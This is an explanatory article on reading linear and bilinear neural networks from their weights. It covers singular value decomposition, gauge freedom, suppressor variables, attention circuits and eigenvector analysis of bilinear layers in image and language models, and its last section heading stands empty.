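# Reading linear and multilinear models from their weights

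## What are linear and multilinear models, and what is it to read one from its weights?

A linear model is a learned function that multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds up the results. A multilinear model may also multiply such sums by one another. The neural networks in everyday use also apply a nonlinear function between their linear steps, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Because linear and multilinear models don't use such functions, each equals one fixed array of numbers. Linear algebra has well-understood ways of taking arrays apart, so a researcher can hope to work out what the model does by studying the array, without running the model.

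### Weights and activations

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Once training ends, they are the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate results the network computes as it turns an input into an output, so they change with each image or sentence.

Most attempts to explain trained networks start from activations. A researcher runs the network on a dataset, records the activations and looks for patterns in them, often with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, ideally ones a person can name. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, objected that such a dictionary describes which features are present, but not how the network forms them or how they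 affect later computation. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) also raises doubts about how much the dictionaries depend on their training data and how they behave on inputs unlike it.

Someone who controls part of the training data can give a network a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when the input contains a trigger. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, trained a classifier of house-number photographs to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner. A test set without diamonds will not reveal this backdoor, however large the set is.

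Weight-based reading means explaining what a model computes from its parameters alone, without running it on data. Its attraction is scope. A pattern in recorded activations holds for the recorded inputs and, with luck, for similar ones, whereas an algebraic fact about the weights holds for every input, including those nobody thought to test. ("Every input" is admittedly broader than one might want, since it takes in vectors that no photograph or sentence would ever produce.)

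Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, likened the weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program, and were surprised that people seldom looked at them beyond the first layer of a vision model. They also saw three reasons for this: a weight between two neurons deep inside a network means little until one knows what those neurons respond to, the connections that matter may run through several layers, and there are far too many weights to inspect one by one. Restricting a model to linear operations and their products helps with the connections that span layers, because multiplying the layers together then gives an exact result. It does not reveal what the neurons respond to or reduce the number of weights.

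### The linear algebra, in one example

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which you can picture as an arrow with a direction and a length. A linear map f takes vectors to vectors and preserves sums and scaling, meaning that f(ax + by) = a f(x) + b f(y) for any vectors x, y and any numbers a, b. A matrix is a linear map written as a table of numbers. Each output number is the sum of one row's entries multiplied by the matching input entries. For example, the matrix W with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1) sends the input (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ + 2x₂, x₁ + x₂).

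The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it sends to zero. For W these are the multiples of (1, −1), so adding any multiple of (1, −1) to an input leaves the output unchanged. For example, (5, 3) and (6, 2) both go to (16, 8). We can prove this for all of the infinitely many inputs just by seeing that W's two columns are equal.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the factor it is rescaled by. W takes (2, 1) to (6, 3), so (2, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3.

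The singular value decomposition splits any matrix, square or not, into channels. Each channel measures the input along one direction, multiplies the result by a non-negative number (the singular value) and writes it out along one output direction. The input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions. W has only one channel with a nonzero singular value, √10 (about 3.16). It reads along (1, 1) and writes along (2, 1). This channel describes W completely, so W adds its two inputs together and outputs the sum in the proportion 2 to 1.

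### Tensors, and three kinds of layer

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and its order is how many it has. A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a third-order tensor has three, so its entries B_ijk fill a box instead of a table. To contract two tensors, one picks an index from each, multiplies the entries in which the two indices agree, and sums. For example, multiplying a matrix by a vector, y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j, is a contraction. Each contraction removes one index from each tensor, so contracting tensors of order n and m gives a tensor of order n + m − 2 (Sharkey, 2023, *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*). Contracting a third-order tensor with a vector therefore gives a matrix, and contracting that matrix with another vector gives a vector.

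The layers at issue come from the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which carry information from one position in a text to another, with feed-forward layers (or MLPs, for multi-layer perceptrons), which transform the vector at each position by itself. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, trained transformers with several kinds of feed-forward layer, among them these three:

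| Layer | Formula | Polynomial in x? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | D(ReLU(Ex)) | No |
| SwiGLU | D(swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx) | No |
| Bilinear | D(Lx ⊙ Rx) | Yes, of degree two |

Here x is the input vector and D, E, L and R are weight matrices. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. SwiGLU is a gated layer, meaning that one branch controls how much of the other gets through. The major language model families PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted it (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). Removing the swish from SwiGLU gives the bilinear layer.

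Only the bilinear layer is multilinear, meaning linear in each of several inputs when the others stay fixed. ReLU is not linear, since ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1 but ReLU(1 − 1) is 0. SwiGLU is linear in only one of its two inputs. If L receives a vector u and R receives a different vector v, the output is linear in v but not in u, because u passes through the nonlinear swish function. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, gives the working rule that such models may use only polynomial nonlinearities.

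Sharkey's note shows how to write the bilinear layer as a third-order tensor. With the output matrix D included, its entries are B_ijk = Σ_h D_ih L_hj R_hk, and the i-th output is Σ_jk B_ijk x_j x_k. Each entry measures how strongly inputs j and k act together on output i. The full tensor is impractical to store. In the model that Shazeer trained, x has 768 entries and the hidden layer of the gated variants has 2,048, so the tensor would hold about 453 million numbers, while the three matrices that generate it hold 4.7 million. A large tensor written this way, as smaller tensors joined along shared indices, is called a tensor network.

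### One input, used twice

The word "bilinear" invites a mistake. Written as a function of two separate vectors, the layer is f(u, v) = D(Lu ⊙ Rv), which is linear in u for a fixed v and linear in v for a fixed u. But the network has only one vector to offer. It uses x in both places and computes f(x, x), which is quadratic in x: double the input and the output quadruples. Sums do not carry over either, since

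f(x + y, x + y) = f(x, x) + f(x, y) + f(y, x) + f(y, y),

and the two mixed terms are interactions that neither x nor y produces by itself.

The smallest case is f(u, v) = u₁v₂, which becomes x₁x₂ when both slots hold x. The result is not linear in x, because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) each give 0 but their sum (1, 1) gives 1. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) treat copying x into both slots as a separate operation, called cloning. Cloning is the only nonlinear step in the layer, and everything after it is multilinear.

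Copying also means that the function doesn't determine a unique tensor. The product x₁x₂ is the same whether the weights multiply u₁ by v₂, or u₂ by v₁, or take half of each. More generally, averaging a tensor over all orders of its input indices, which is called symmetrisation, doesn't change the function. For two inputs, this holds because any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part A, with Aᵀ = −A, and xᵀAx equals its own negative, so it is zero. *CP-MLPs* (2026) states the same fact as a lemma for any number of inputs. So along any output direction, a bilinear layer computes xᵀQx for some symmetric matrix Q, called its interaction matrix. For x₁x₂, Q has 0 on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. The usual way to start reading a trained layer is to look at the eigenvectors of Q.

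### The appended 1

Many layers add a fixed vector b, a bias, after multiplying by a matrix. Strictly speaking Lx + b is not linear, since a zero input gives b and not zero. The standard remedy is to lengthen the input by a constant, x′ = (1, x), and to attach b to the matrix as an extra first column, L′ = [b L]. Then L′x′ = Lx + b, and the bias has become an ordinary weight. A bilinear layer with biases b and c works the same way: (Lx + b) ⊙ (Rx + c) = L′x′ ⊙ R′x′, with b in L′ and c in R′. (The formula printed by Pearce and colleagues has the second bias in both matrices, which is a slip.)

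Suppose a layer with a single input x computes (2x + 1)(3x + 4) = 6x² + 11x + 4. On the lengthened input (1, x), its interaction matrix has rows (4, 5.5) and (5.5, 6). The top-left entry, 4, is the constant term, the two entries of 5.5 add up to the coefficient of x, and 6 is the coefficient of x².

The constant restores the lower-degree terms, which matters more as layers are added. Dooms and colleagues point out that a stack of n bilinear layers without biases can express only terms of degree exactly 2ⁿ. With three layers, that means only products of eight inputs, which is a poor match for real problems, where low-degree terms often account for much of the output. With the appended 1, the stack can express every degree up to 2ⁿ. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues accordingly define a multilinear model as one fixed weight tensor contracted with n copies of (1, x).

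### From attention circuits to whole models

The bilinear layer existed before anyone was interested in reading it. Shazeer traces it to language models that Mnih and Hinton built in 2007, and his own concern was performance. Weight-based reading of transformers began with the attention layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic studied small transformers with at most two layers, all of them attention. They noticed that if one records the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and then freezes them, the model's output scores become a linear function of the tokens, the word fragments it reads. One can then multiply the weight matrices together and look up in the product how one token affects the prediction of another. They left out the feed-forward layers, which hold about two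 thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, because they had had much less success with them.

In a 2023 note, Sharkey proposed to fill the gap by making the feed-forward layer bilinear. After one round of attention, the input to this layer is the sum of the token's own vector and what each attention head (one of several attention units working in parallel) added. Because a bilinear layer is linear in each slot, this sum multiplies out into separate terms that each pair the token with itself, the token with a head, or one head with another. A ReLU layer cannot be expanded this way. However, Sharkey kept ordinary attention, whose patterns depend on the input, so his expression becomes a fixed array only once those patterns are frozen. His note also contains only algebra and does not study a trained model.

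Work on trained models began in 2024, when *Weight-based Decomposition* and then Pearce and colleagues decomposed single bilinear layers into eigenvectors, in image classifiers and small language models. In 2025 Dooms and colleagues analysed a stack of these layers as a single tensor network. By 2026 Riggs had trained language models of about 500 million parameters in which attention was also a product of linear operations. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues had also found a way to compare two whole multilinear models from their weights.

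Other researchers have tried to apply tensor methods to ordinary transformers without altering them. *TensorLens* (Atad et al., 2026) expresses an entire standard transformer, including its activation functions, as one linear operator built from a high-order tensor. The operator depends on the input, so each new text requires running the model first to find its operator.

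## How far can a linear model be read from its weights?

A deep linear network multiplies its input x by a series of weight matrices, with no nonlinearity between them. With L layers, the output is W_L…W₂W₁x. The product W = W_L…W₁ is a single matrix that gives the same output as the full network for every input, so depth adds nothing to what the network can express. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, expect such networks to do poorly on complex problems. These networks are still a good place to begin, because any difficulty in reading their weights can't come from nonlinearity.

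### The list of channels

The channels of the singular value decomposition add up to W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with strengths s, input patterns v and outputs u. Take a made-up network that stores facts about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Each has its own input, which is 1 for that thing and 0 otherwise. The three outputs stand for "grows", "moves" and "has roots", so W has the rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). It has two channels:

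| Strength | Input pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|
| √6 ≈ 2.45 | (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | (2, 1, 1)/√6 |
| √2 ≈ 1.41 | (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | (0, 1, −1)/√2 |

The stronger channel responds equally to all four things and outputs their average: all four grow, half move and half have roots. The weaker channel separates animals from plants. For the canary, the channels contribute (1, ½, ½) and (0, ½, −½), which add up to the correct answer, (1, 1, 0). These two channels describe W completely, because W maps to zero any part of an input at right angles to both patterns (its null space).

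However, it may not be the list a person would have written. "Animals grow and move" and "plants grow and have roots" describe the same W just as exactly. The decomposition can't return these two rules, because their outputs, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), share "grows" and so aren't at right angles. If two channels have equal strength, any rotation of the pair is an equally valid decomposition, and if they are nearly equal, a little noise in the weights can mix them. Recording one input in grams instead of kilograms also changes the directions of the singular vectors, because it divides that input's weights by a thousand, although the model's predictions stay the same.

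### How training builds the channels

Saxe and colleagues worked out how these channels form in a network with two weight matrices trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce the error. They assumed orthogonal inputs, as in the example above, so the network only has to learn the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. They call the channels of this matrix modes.

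For a mode of strength s, let a be the size of the weights from its input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the size of the weights from there to its output. The network's own strength in this mode is the product ab, and training changes the two factors at the rates

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each factor grows in proportion to the other. If both start out tiny, almost nothing happens for a long time. Then the growth feeds on itself, and ab climbs steeply and levels off at s. If a and b start out equal, the whole process takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), where ε is both the starting strength and the remaining error at which one stops the clock. With ε = 0.001, the stronger mode of the example takes about 3.2τ and the weaker one about 5.1τ, so the network picks up what living things have in common before it separates animals from plants.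 A single matrix trained on the same data would show no such order, because all its modes approach their targets at the same relative rate.

The formulas are exact only when the starting weights keep the modes from interfering with one another. Saxe and colleagues therefore also simulated networks with 32 inputs and 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights stayed reasonably close to the predicted curves. A network with a smooth nonlinearity, tanh, did too, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this result probably depends on the task. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) reproduced the strongest-first order on linear regression problems.

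If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes, the trained network keeps only the strongest modes. Either way, its singular vectors equal those of the correlations in the training data, so reading the weights tells you about the data as well as the model. This result depends on the inputs being orthogonal, which real inputs rarely are.

### Why the separate layers have no fixed meaning

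So far the object of study has been W. One might hope to learn more from the individual layers, for example what each hidden unit stands for. But take any invertible matrix M and insert M⁻¹M between two layers:

W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁).

In a two-layer linear network with weights W₁ and W₂, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, changes both layers but not their product. This is called gauge freedom, and with h hidden units, M has h² entries to choose. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) treats this freedom as a reason not to interpret single units. One network may have a unit that responds to a particular grandmother's face while an equivalent network has no such unit, and which one training finds is a matter of luck.

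Training doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the equations of Saxe and colleagues, a² − b² stays constant during training, where a and b are a mode's strengths in the two layers. The way a mode's strength is split between the layers therefore depends on the starting weights, and we can't learn anything about the task from it.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every pair of weight matrices with which a two-layer linear network can solve a given task. To show how much these solutions can differ, they took a network that places items in a hierarchy and chose weights that make the items' hidden activations form an elephant when plotted. The network still solves the task equally well. The elephant would also appear in recorded activations, so gauge freedom is as much a problem for activation-based methods as for weight-based ones.

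The solutions with the smallest total squared weights have less freedom. They have the form W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ, where S holds the singular values, V and U hold the input and output patterns, and R is any rotation or reflection. The task then fixes the angles and distances between hidden activations, although the individual units remain arbitrary. Training methods that penalise large weights favour such solutions. Braun and colleagues showed that robustness to noise in the weights also fixes these angles and distances, whereas low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not.

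The product W is the safer thing to read, since no choice of M affects it. (Stacks of bilinear layers have a similar freedom.)

### A large weight on an input that carries no signal

Even W is easy to misread when inputs are correlated. The standard example comes from a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses a version of it. Suppose a model has to recover a signal from two measurements, x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise. The best weights are (1, −1), because subtracting x₂ removes the noise exactly. If the signal is 3 and the noise is 5, the inputs are (8, 5) and the output is 3. If the noise is −2 instead, the inputs are (1, −2) and the output is still 3.

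The two weights are equally large, but x₂ by itself carries no information about the signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model has to use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. Lighting and weather can be suppressor variables in photographs.

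The extra weight comes from the correlation between the inputs. A best-fitting linear model satisfies WΣₓₓ = Σᵧₓ, where Σₓₓ holds the covariances among the inputs and Σᵧₓ those between target and inputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, Σₓₓ is the identity matrix and the weights equal the covariances with the target. Otherwise W = Σᵧₓ Σₓₓ⁻¹, if Σₓₓ is invertible. In the example, if signal and noise are independent and both have variance 1, Σᵧₓ is (1, 0), which correctly shows that x₂ is unrelated to the signal. Multiplying by the inverse of Σₓₓ, whose rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 2), gives the weights (1, −1).

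Now suppose that x₁ is a household's income, x₂ is its spending and the target is its savings. The best weights are again (1, −1), but x₂ may now be strongly related to the target. We cannot distinguish this case from the noisy measurement by the weights, because they are identical. The two cases differ in their covariances, which have to come from data.

Brain researchers routinely correct for this with the Haufe transformation, which replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. For the noisy measurement, it gives (1, 0). For a household whose income and spending are independent and have variance 1, it gives (1, −1). *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to connections between brain regions. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human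 Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings, where a decoder can put weight on places with no relevant signal to cancel noise. The correction works, but it depends on the covariance of the data, so it can't be computed from the weights alone.

The weights do show how the model behaves. If x₂ rises by one and x₁ stays fixed, the output falls by one, whatever the inputs represent. Whether x₂ counts as "important" depends on what the reader wants to know. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes an input's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the target, and argues that an input without such a relation should not count as important. That seems right for a scientist using a model to learn about a disease, but less convincing for an auditor. If a rule forbids an insurer to use age, a model that uses age as a suppressor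 breaks the rule, and the auditor can see this from the weight on age but not from age's correlation with the outcome.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that the same problem affects common methods for explaining machine-learning models.

Braun and colleagues show that the training data do not constrain W in directions where the training inputs never varied. The weights still determine exactly how the model responds to an input that varies in those directions, but that response need not reflect anything in the training data.

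### Attention with the pattern held fixed

Attention-only transformers are the ordinary transformers closest to a linear language model. Elhage and colleagues started with the case of no attention layers. An embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector, and an unembedding matrix W_U turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. The product W_U W_E is then a single table of which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

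An attention head adds two more products. The QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, takes the vectors at two positions and gives a score for how much the later position should draw on the earlier one. Softmax turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1, which form the attention pattern A. The OV matrix, W_O W_V, determines what the head writes for a given attention pattern. The four matrices have the same gauge freedom as the layers of a linear network, which is a good reason to read only the two products.

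With the pattern fixed, a one-layer model multiplies out into a sum of paths. If tⱼ is the token at position j, the scores for the token after position i are

W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U Wʰ_OV W_E tⱼ,

with one direct path and one path through each head h from each position j (leaving out biases and normalisation). Multiplying the QK matrix by the embeddings on both sides gives another table, of how strongly each token attends to each other token.

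Together, the two tables give rules about three tokens. For example, an earlier "Israel" and a present "K" make "nes" more likely, on the way to "Knesset". The tables also explain some errors. A head that learns "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because one table links the present word to "keep", the other links "keep" to the next word, and neither covers all three. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights. Reading weights is most useful in cases like this, where it identifies a specific mistake and the reason for it.

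With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, however, each table has some 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues also looked for summaries. A positive eigenvalue of W_U W_OV W_E means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores, which suggests copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying. They noted that this isn't proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the score of some tokens that it supposedly copies. Correlated inputs also make the weights harder to interpret, because a head may have zero weight for a useful pair of tokens when another head already accounts for that pair.

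The linear formula holds only while the attention pattern A is fixed. Changing one word can change A, and the formula for the old text then gives wrong output scores for the new one. In a one-layer model, the attention scores before the softmax can still be read from a fixed table. In a two-layer model, the second layer's input already contains the output of the first layer's heads, so the second layer's attention scores depend on the first layer's patterns. Heads can also form chains, in which one head moves information that another has already moved. The paths still add up exactly to the model's output once all the patterns are known, but finding the patterns for a given text requires running the model.

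### Singular vectors in trained transformers

A standard transformer is not linear as a whole, but one can still decompose many of its matrices. In 2022, two researchers did this for the OV and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2. They multiplied each singular vector by the unembedding matrix and listed the tokens with the highest scores. Many lists had an obvious theme, such as fire or politics, whereas random matrices gave no themes. Deleting the "fire" direction from one head made the model less likely to write "fire" where that was the expected word, but deleting a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. The method also failed on QK matrices.

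Later work returned to the QK matrices without requiring their singular vectors to correspond to lists of words. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when a singular vector should match a feature, meaning a direction that stands for something the model uses. They built a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and trained its one attention head to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the later token and another in the earlier one. The trained QK matrix had a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along the two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, all 20 pairs matched singular vectors.

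Their theorem for a single pair also shows when the match fails. The singular vectors are proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x and Σ_Y⁻¹y, where x and y are the two features and Σ_X and Σ_Y measure how the features in each token spread over the available directions. The singular vectors match the features if the spread is even; otherwise the inverse matrices tilt them, much as correlated inputs tilt the weights of a linear model towards suppressors. The tilt can be modest in practice. When Franco and colleagues spread their toy features about as unevenly as the features they estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between feature and singular vector stayed above 0.75, where 1 means the same direction.

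Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers tested a prediction instead. If singular vectors match features, a few channels should account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others. They tested this in Pythia-160M, a small language model, on sentences where the model must predict which of two people receives something. One to four channels were typically enough in the heads they examined. The effect vanished when they randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values. This is good evidence that the directions matter, but it doesn't establish what any of them means.

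In the same experiment, the largest contributions often came from channels with some of the smallest singular values, so looking only at the strongest channels can miss them. *Small Singular Values Matter* supports this by showing that both the largest and the smallest singular values in trained transformers differ from those of random matrices. A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches an input of standard length along one channel. How often inputs fall along that channel, and how large they are, again depends on the data.

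Other researchers have used the decomposition to split up components previously treated as units. *Beyond Components* reports several independent computations inside a single head or feed-forward layer, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes reading feed-forward matrices this way instead of training a sparse autoencoder. The rank of a matrix limits how many channels it can be split into. In their toy model, Franco and colleagues found that when a head has to detect more features than it has dimensions, some features share a channel.

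Naming the channels is still the weak point. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) used an automatic labelling method on the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The labels were readable, but the paper cites evidence that the method can also produce plausible labels for random directions. An intervention is more persuasive. Setting one singular value to zero damaged the attention score in an example involving the word "pumpkin", which at least shows that the head was using that channel.

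## How is a single bilinear layer read, and what has that shown in trained models?

The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into channels that each read one input direction. A bilinear layer multiplies its inputs together, so it has no such channels. For a given output direction, however, it reduces to one symmetric matrix, whose eigenvectors serve much the same purpose. Pearce and colleagues developed this method and tried it on image classifiers and small language models. Other researchers have since applied it to game-playing agents and arithmetic.

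### From three weight matrices to one

The tensor B of a bilinear layer D(Lx ⊙ Rx) comes from multiplying out the two weighted sums in each hidden unit h. For the i-th output, this gives

Σ_h D_ih (Σ_j L_hj x_j)(Σ_k R_hk x_k) = Σ_jk B_ijk x_j x_k, with B_ijk = Σ_h D_ih L_hj R_hk.

An output direction u is a list of weights for the outputs. For example, to study a classifier's score for the digit 3, we set u to 1 for that score and 0 for the others. Contracting B with u gives the matrix M_jk = Σ_i u_i B_ijk, and the output along u is xᵀMx. We can compute M without building the full tensor by using M = Lᵀ diag(Dᵀu) R, where diag places a list of numbers on the diagonal of a matrix.

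Only the symmetric part of M, the interaction matrix Q = (M + Mᵀ)/2, affects the output. For example, if M₁₂ is 0.7 and M₂₁ is 0.1, both entries are 0.4 in Q. The antisymmetric part has the entries 0.3 and −0.3, which contribute 0.3x₁x₂ − 0.3x₂x₁ = 0 for every input.

### Eigenvectors turn the output into a sum of squares

Every symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another, with real eigenvalues. (A matrix that isn't symmetric may have neither, which is the practical reason for symmetrising.) If the eigenvectors vᵢ have length 1 and eigenvalues λᵢ, then Q = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, and the output along u is

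xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)².

Each term projects the input onto one eigenvector, squares the result and multiplies it by the corresponding eigenvalue. Terms with positive eigenvalues can only raise the output, and those with negative eigenvalues can only lower it. No term involves two eigenvectors, so all the interactions between inputs are inside the squares.

The product x₁x₂ shows how this works. Its interaction matrix Q has the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The eigenvalues solve λ² − ¼ = 0, so they are ½ and −½. Multiplying Q by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), which is ½ times (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½), which is −½ times (1, −1). Scaled to length 1, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the sum of squares becomes

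x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4.

For the input (3, 5) this is (64 − 4)/4 = 15. For (3, 0) it is (9 − 9)/4 = 0, because the two terms cancel. Both eigenvectors are needed to show that x₁ matters only when x₂ is nonzero. Someone who looked only at the positive eigenvector would conclude that the layer responds to the sum of the inputs and that x₁ has an effect by itself.

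Other choices of squares also work. For instance, x₁x₂ = ((2x₁ + x₂/2)² − (2x₁ − x₂/2)²)/4 is just as exact. The eigendecomposition gives the version whose directions are at right angles. Like singular vectors, these directions need not match the concepts a person would use. Pearce and colleagues name this as a limitation and expect it to matter most when many eigenvalues are large.

When only a few eigenvalues are large, one can drop the rest. This gives the closest approximation to Q with that number of eigenvectors. If no dropped eigenvalue is larger than ε in absolute value, the output along u changes by at most ε times the squared length of x, because the squares (vᵢ·x)² add up to at most that squared length. With ε = 0.02, the error is at most 0.18 for any input of length 3. Pearce and colleagues suggest that bounds of this kind might one day support safety guarantees.

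### What the reader has to know in advance

The eigendecomposition needs an output direction to start from. Pearce and colleagues distinguish three situations:

| Already known | What to do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful input and output directions | Rewrite B in terms of them | How strongly each pair of input features drives each output feature |
| Meaningful output directions | Find the eigenvectors of Q for each | The input patterns that raise or lower each output |
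| Neither | Flatten B into a matrix and apply the singular value decomposition | The strongest output directions, each with its own interaction matrix |

If the input is a sum of known features, x = Σ_b z_b f_b, then the output along a known direction g is Σ_bc z_b z_c (Σ_ijk g_i B_ijk f_bj f_ck). The part in brackets depends only on the weights and the chosen directions, and is a table of how much each pair of features contributes. If few features are present at a time, only a few entries matter for any one input.

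When only output directions are known, the interaction matrix and its eigenvectors are enough to read the layer. A direction can combine several outputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear Decomposition*, point out that the difference between two symmetric matrices is also symmetric, so one can study why a model prefers one answer to another by subtracting the two answers' interaction matrices.

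If the reader knows neither, the higher-order singular value decomposition can supply candidate directions. One flattens each output's interaction matrix into a row, stacks the rows, and applies the ordinary singular value decomposition. Each resulting channel pairs an output direction with a row that can be reshaped into a symmetric matrix, which has its own eigenvectors.

### A classifier with a known rule

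Testing whether eigenvectors show what a model computes requires a model whose rule is known. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from a challenge that Stephen Casper set in 2023. Contestants received a network trained to classify images of handwritten digits as true or false, and had to work out the rule. An image is "true" if it closely resembles one particular picture of a 1, or if it resembles that picture's complement, with light and dark swapped.

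Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was 0.19, and the others were all between −0.04 and 0.02. The eigenvector with the large eigenvalue showed the target picture and was enough on its own to do the task. It can cover both halves of the rule because swapping light and dark only flips the sign of the measurement, and squaring removes the sign. The small eigenvectors seemed to fit quirks of the training images and disappeared with stronger regularisation, meaning changes to training that discourage a model from memorising its data.

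This model needed biases, unlike the others in the paper. A yes-or-no answer requires a threshold, and a purely quadratic layer has no constant term to set one. Without biases, the model used quadratic regularities in the images that did not generalize well to new images.

Researchers who had solved the original challenge needed the dataset, a hint about what to look for and several methods. Pearce and colleagues found the rule from the eigenvectors without any of these. The comparison favors their method, though, because they replaced the network in the challenge with one that the method could handle, and because the rule, which depends on resemblance to a picture or its complement, is almost exactly what one squared measurement computes. The experiment shows that the method recovers a rule that fits the architecture, but it gives little evidence about rules that don't fit.

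### Digits and clothes

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on image classification, using MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of images of clothes. Their network maps an image's 784 pixels linearly to 512 numbers, passes these through a bilinear layer with 512 hidden units, and combines the results linearly into ten scores, one per class. They computed the eigenvectors for each score and multiplied them back through the first linear map, which turns each eigenvector into a picture with positive and negative regions. An image produces a large value if it overlaps strongly with only one of these regions, and a value near zero if it overlaps equally with both.

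Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. The strongest negative ones respond to signs that the digit is something else, such as an upward curve at the top right. For the digit 4, the main negative eigenvector responds to a stroke that would turn the 4 into a 9. In the clothing model, the eigenvectors respond to particular edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

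Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues can matter more than those with positive ones. For the digit 5, the largest positive eigenvalue is 0.14 and the most negative is −0.18. In one test image, a badly drawn 5 matched the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well, and the model classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 the least. In another, the model misclassified a 2 as a 7. The 2 had a flat top and a steep slanted stroke, which matched the strongest eigenvector for 7 better than those for 2.

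Looking at one eigenvector at a time can also mislead. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The strongest negative eigenvector for 1 responds to a horizontal line across the middle, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks, so the contributions of the two eigenvectors probably cancel on a 4. This is the same cancellation as in the formula for x₁x₂. The positive and negative regions of another eigenvector for 1 showed 1s with different slants. Squaring removes the sign, so one eigenvector can represent two different patterns.

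Without being given any output directions, the higher-order decomposition found some that made partial sense. The strongest, with a singular value of 0.63, separated digits with a clear vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one (mainly 5). The next, at 0.56, separated digits by the orientation of the top stroke. Weaker directions were harder to describe, and Pearce and colleagues found the result no easier to interpret than the digit-by-digit analysis. They expect the method to be more useful for models with many more outputs.

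### How few eigenvectors are enough

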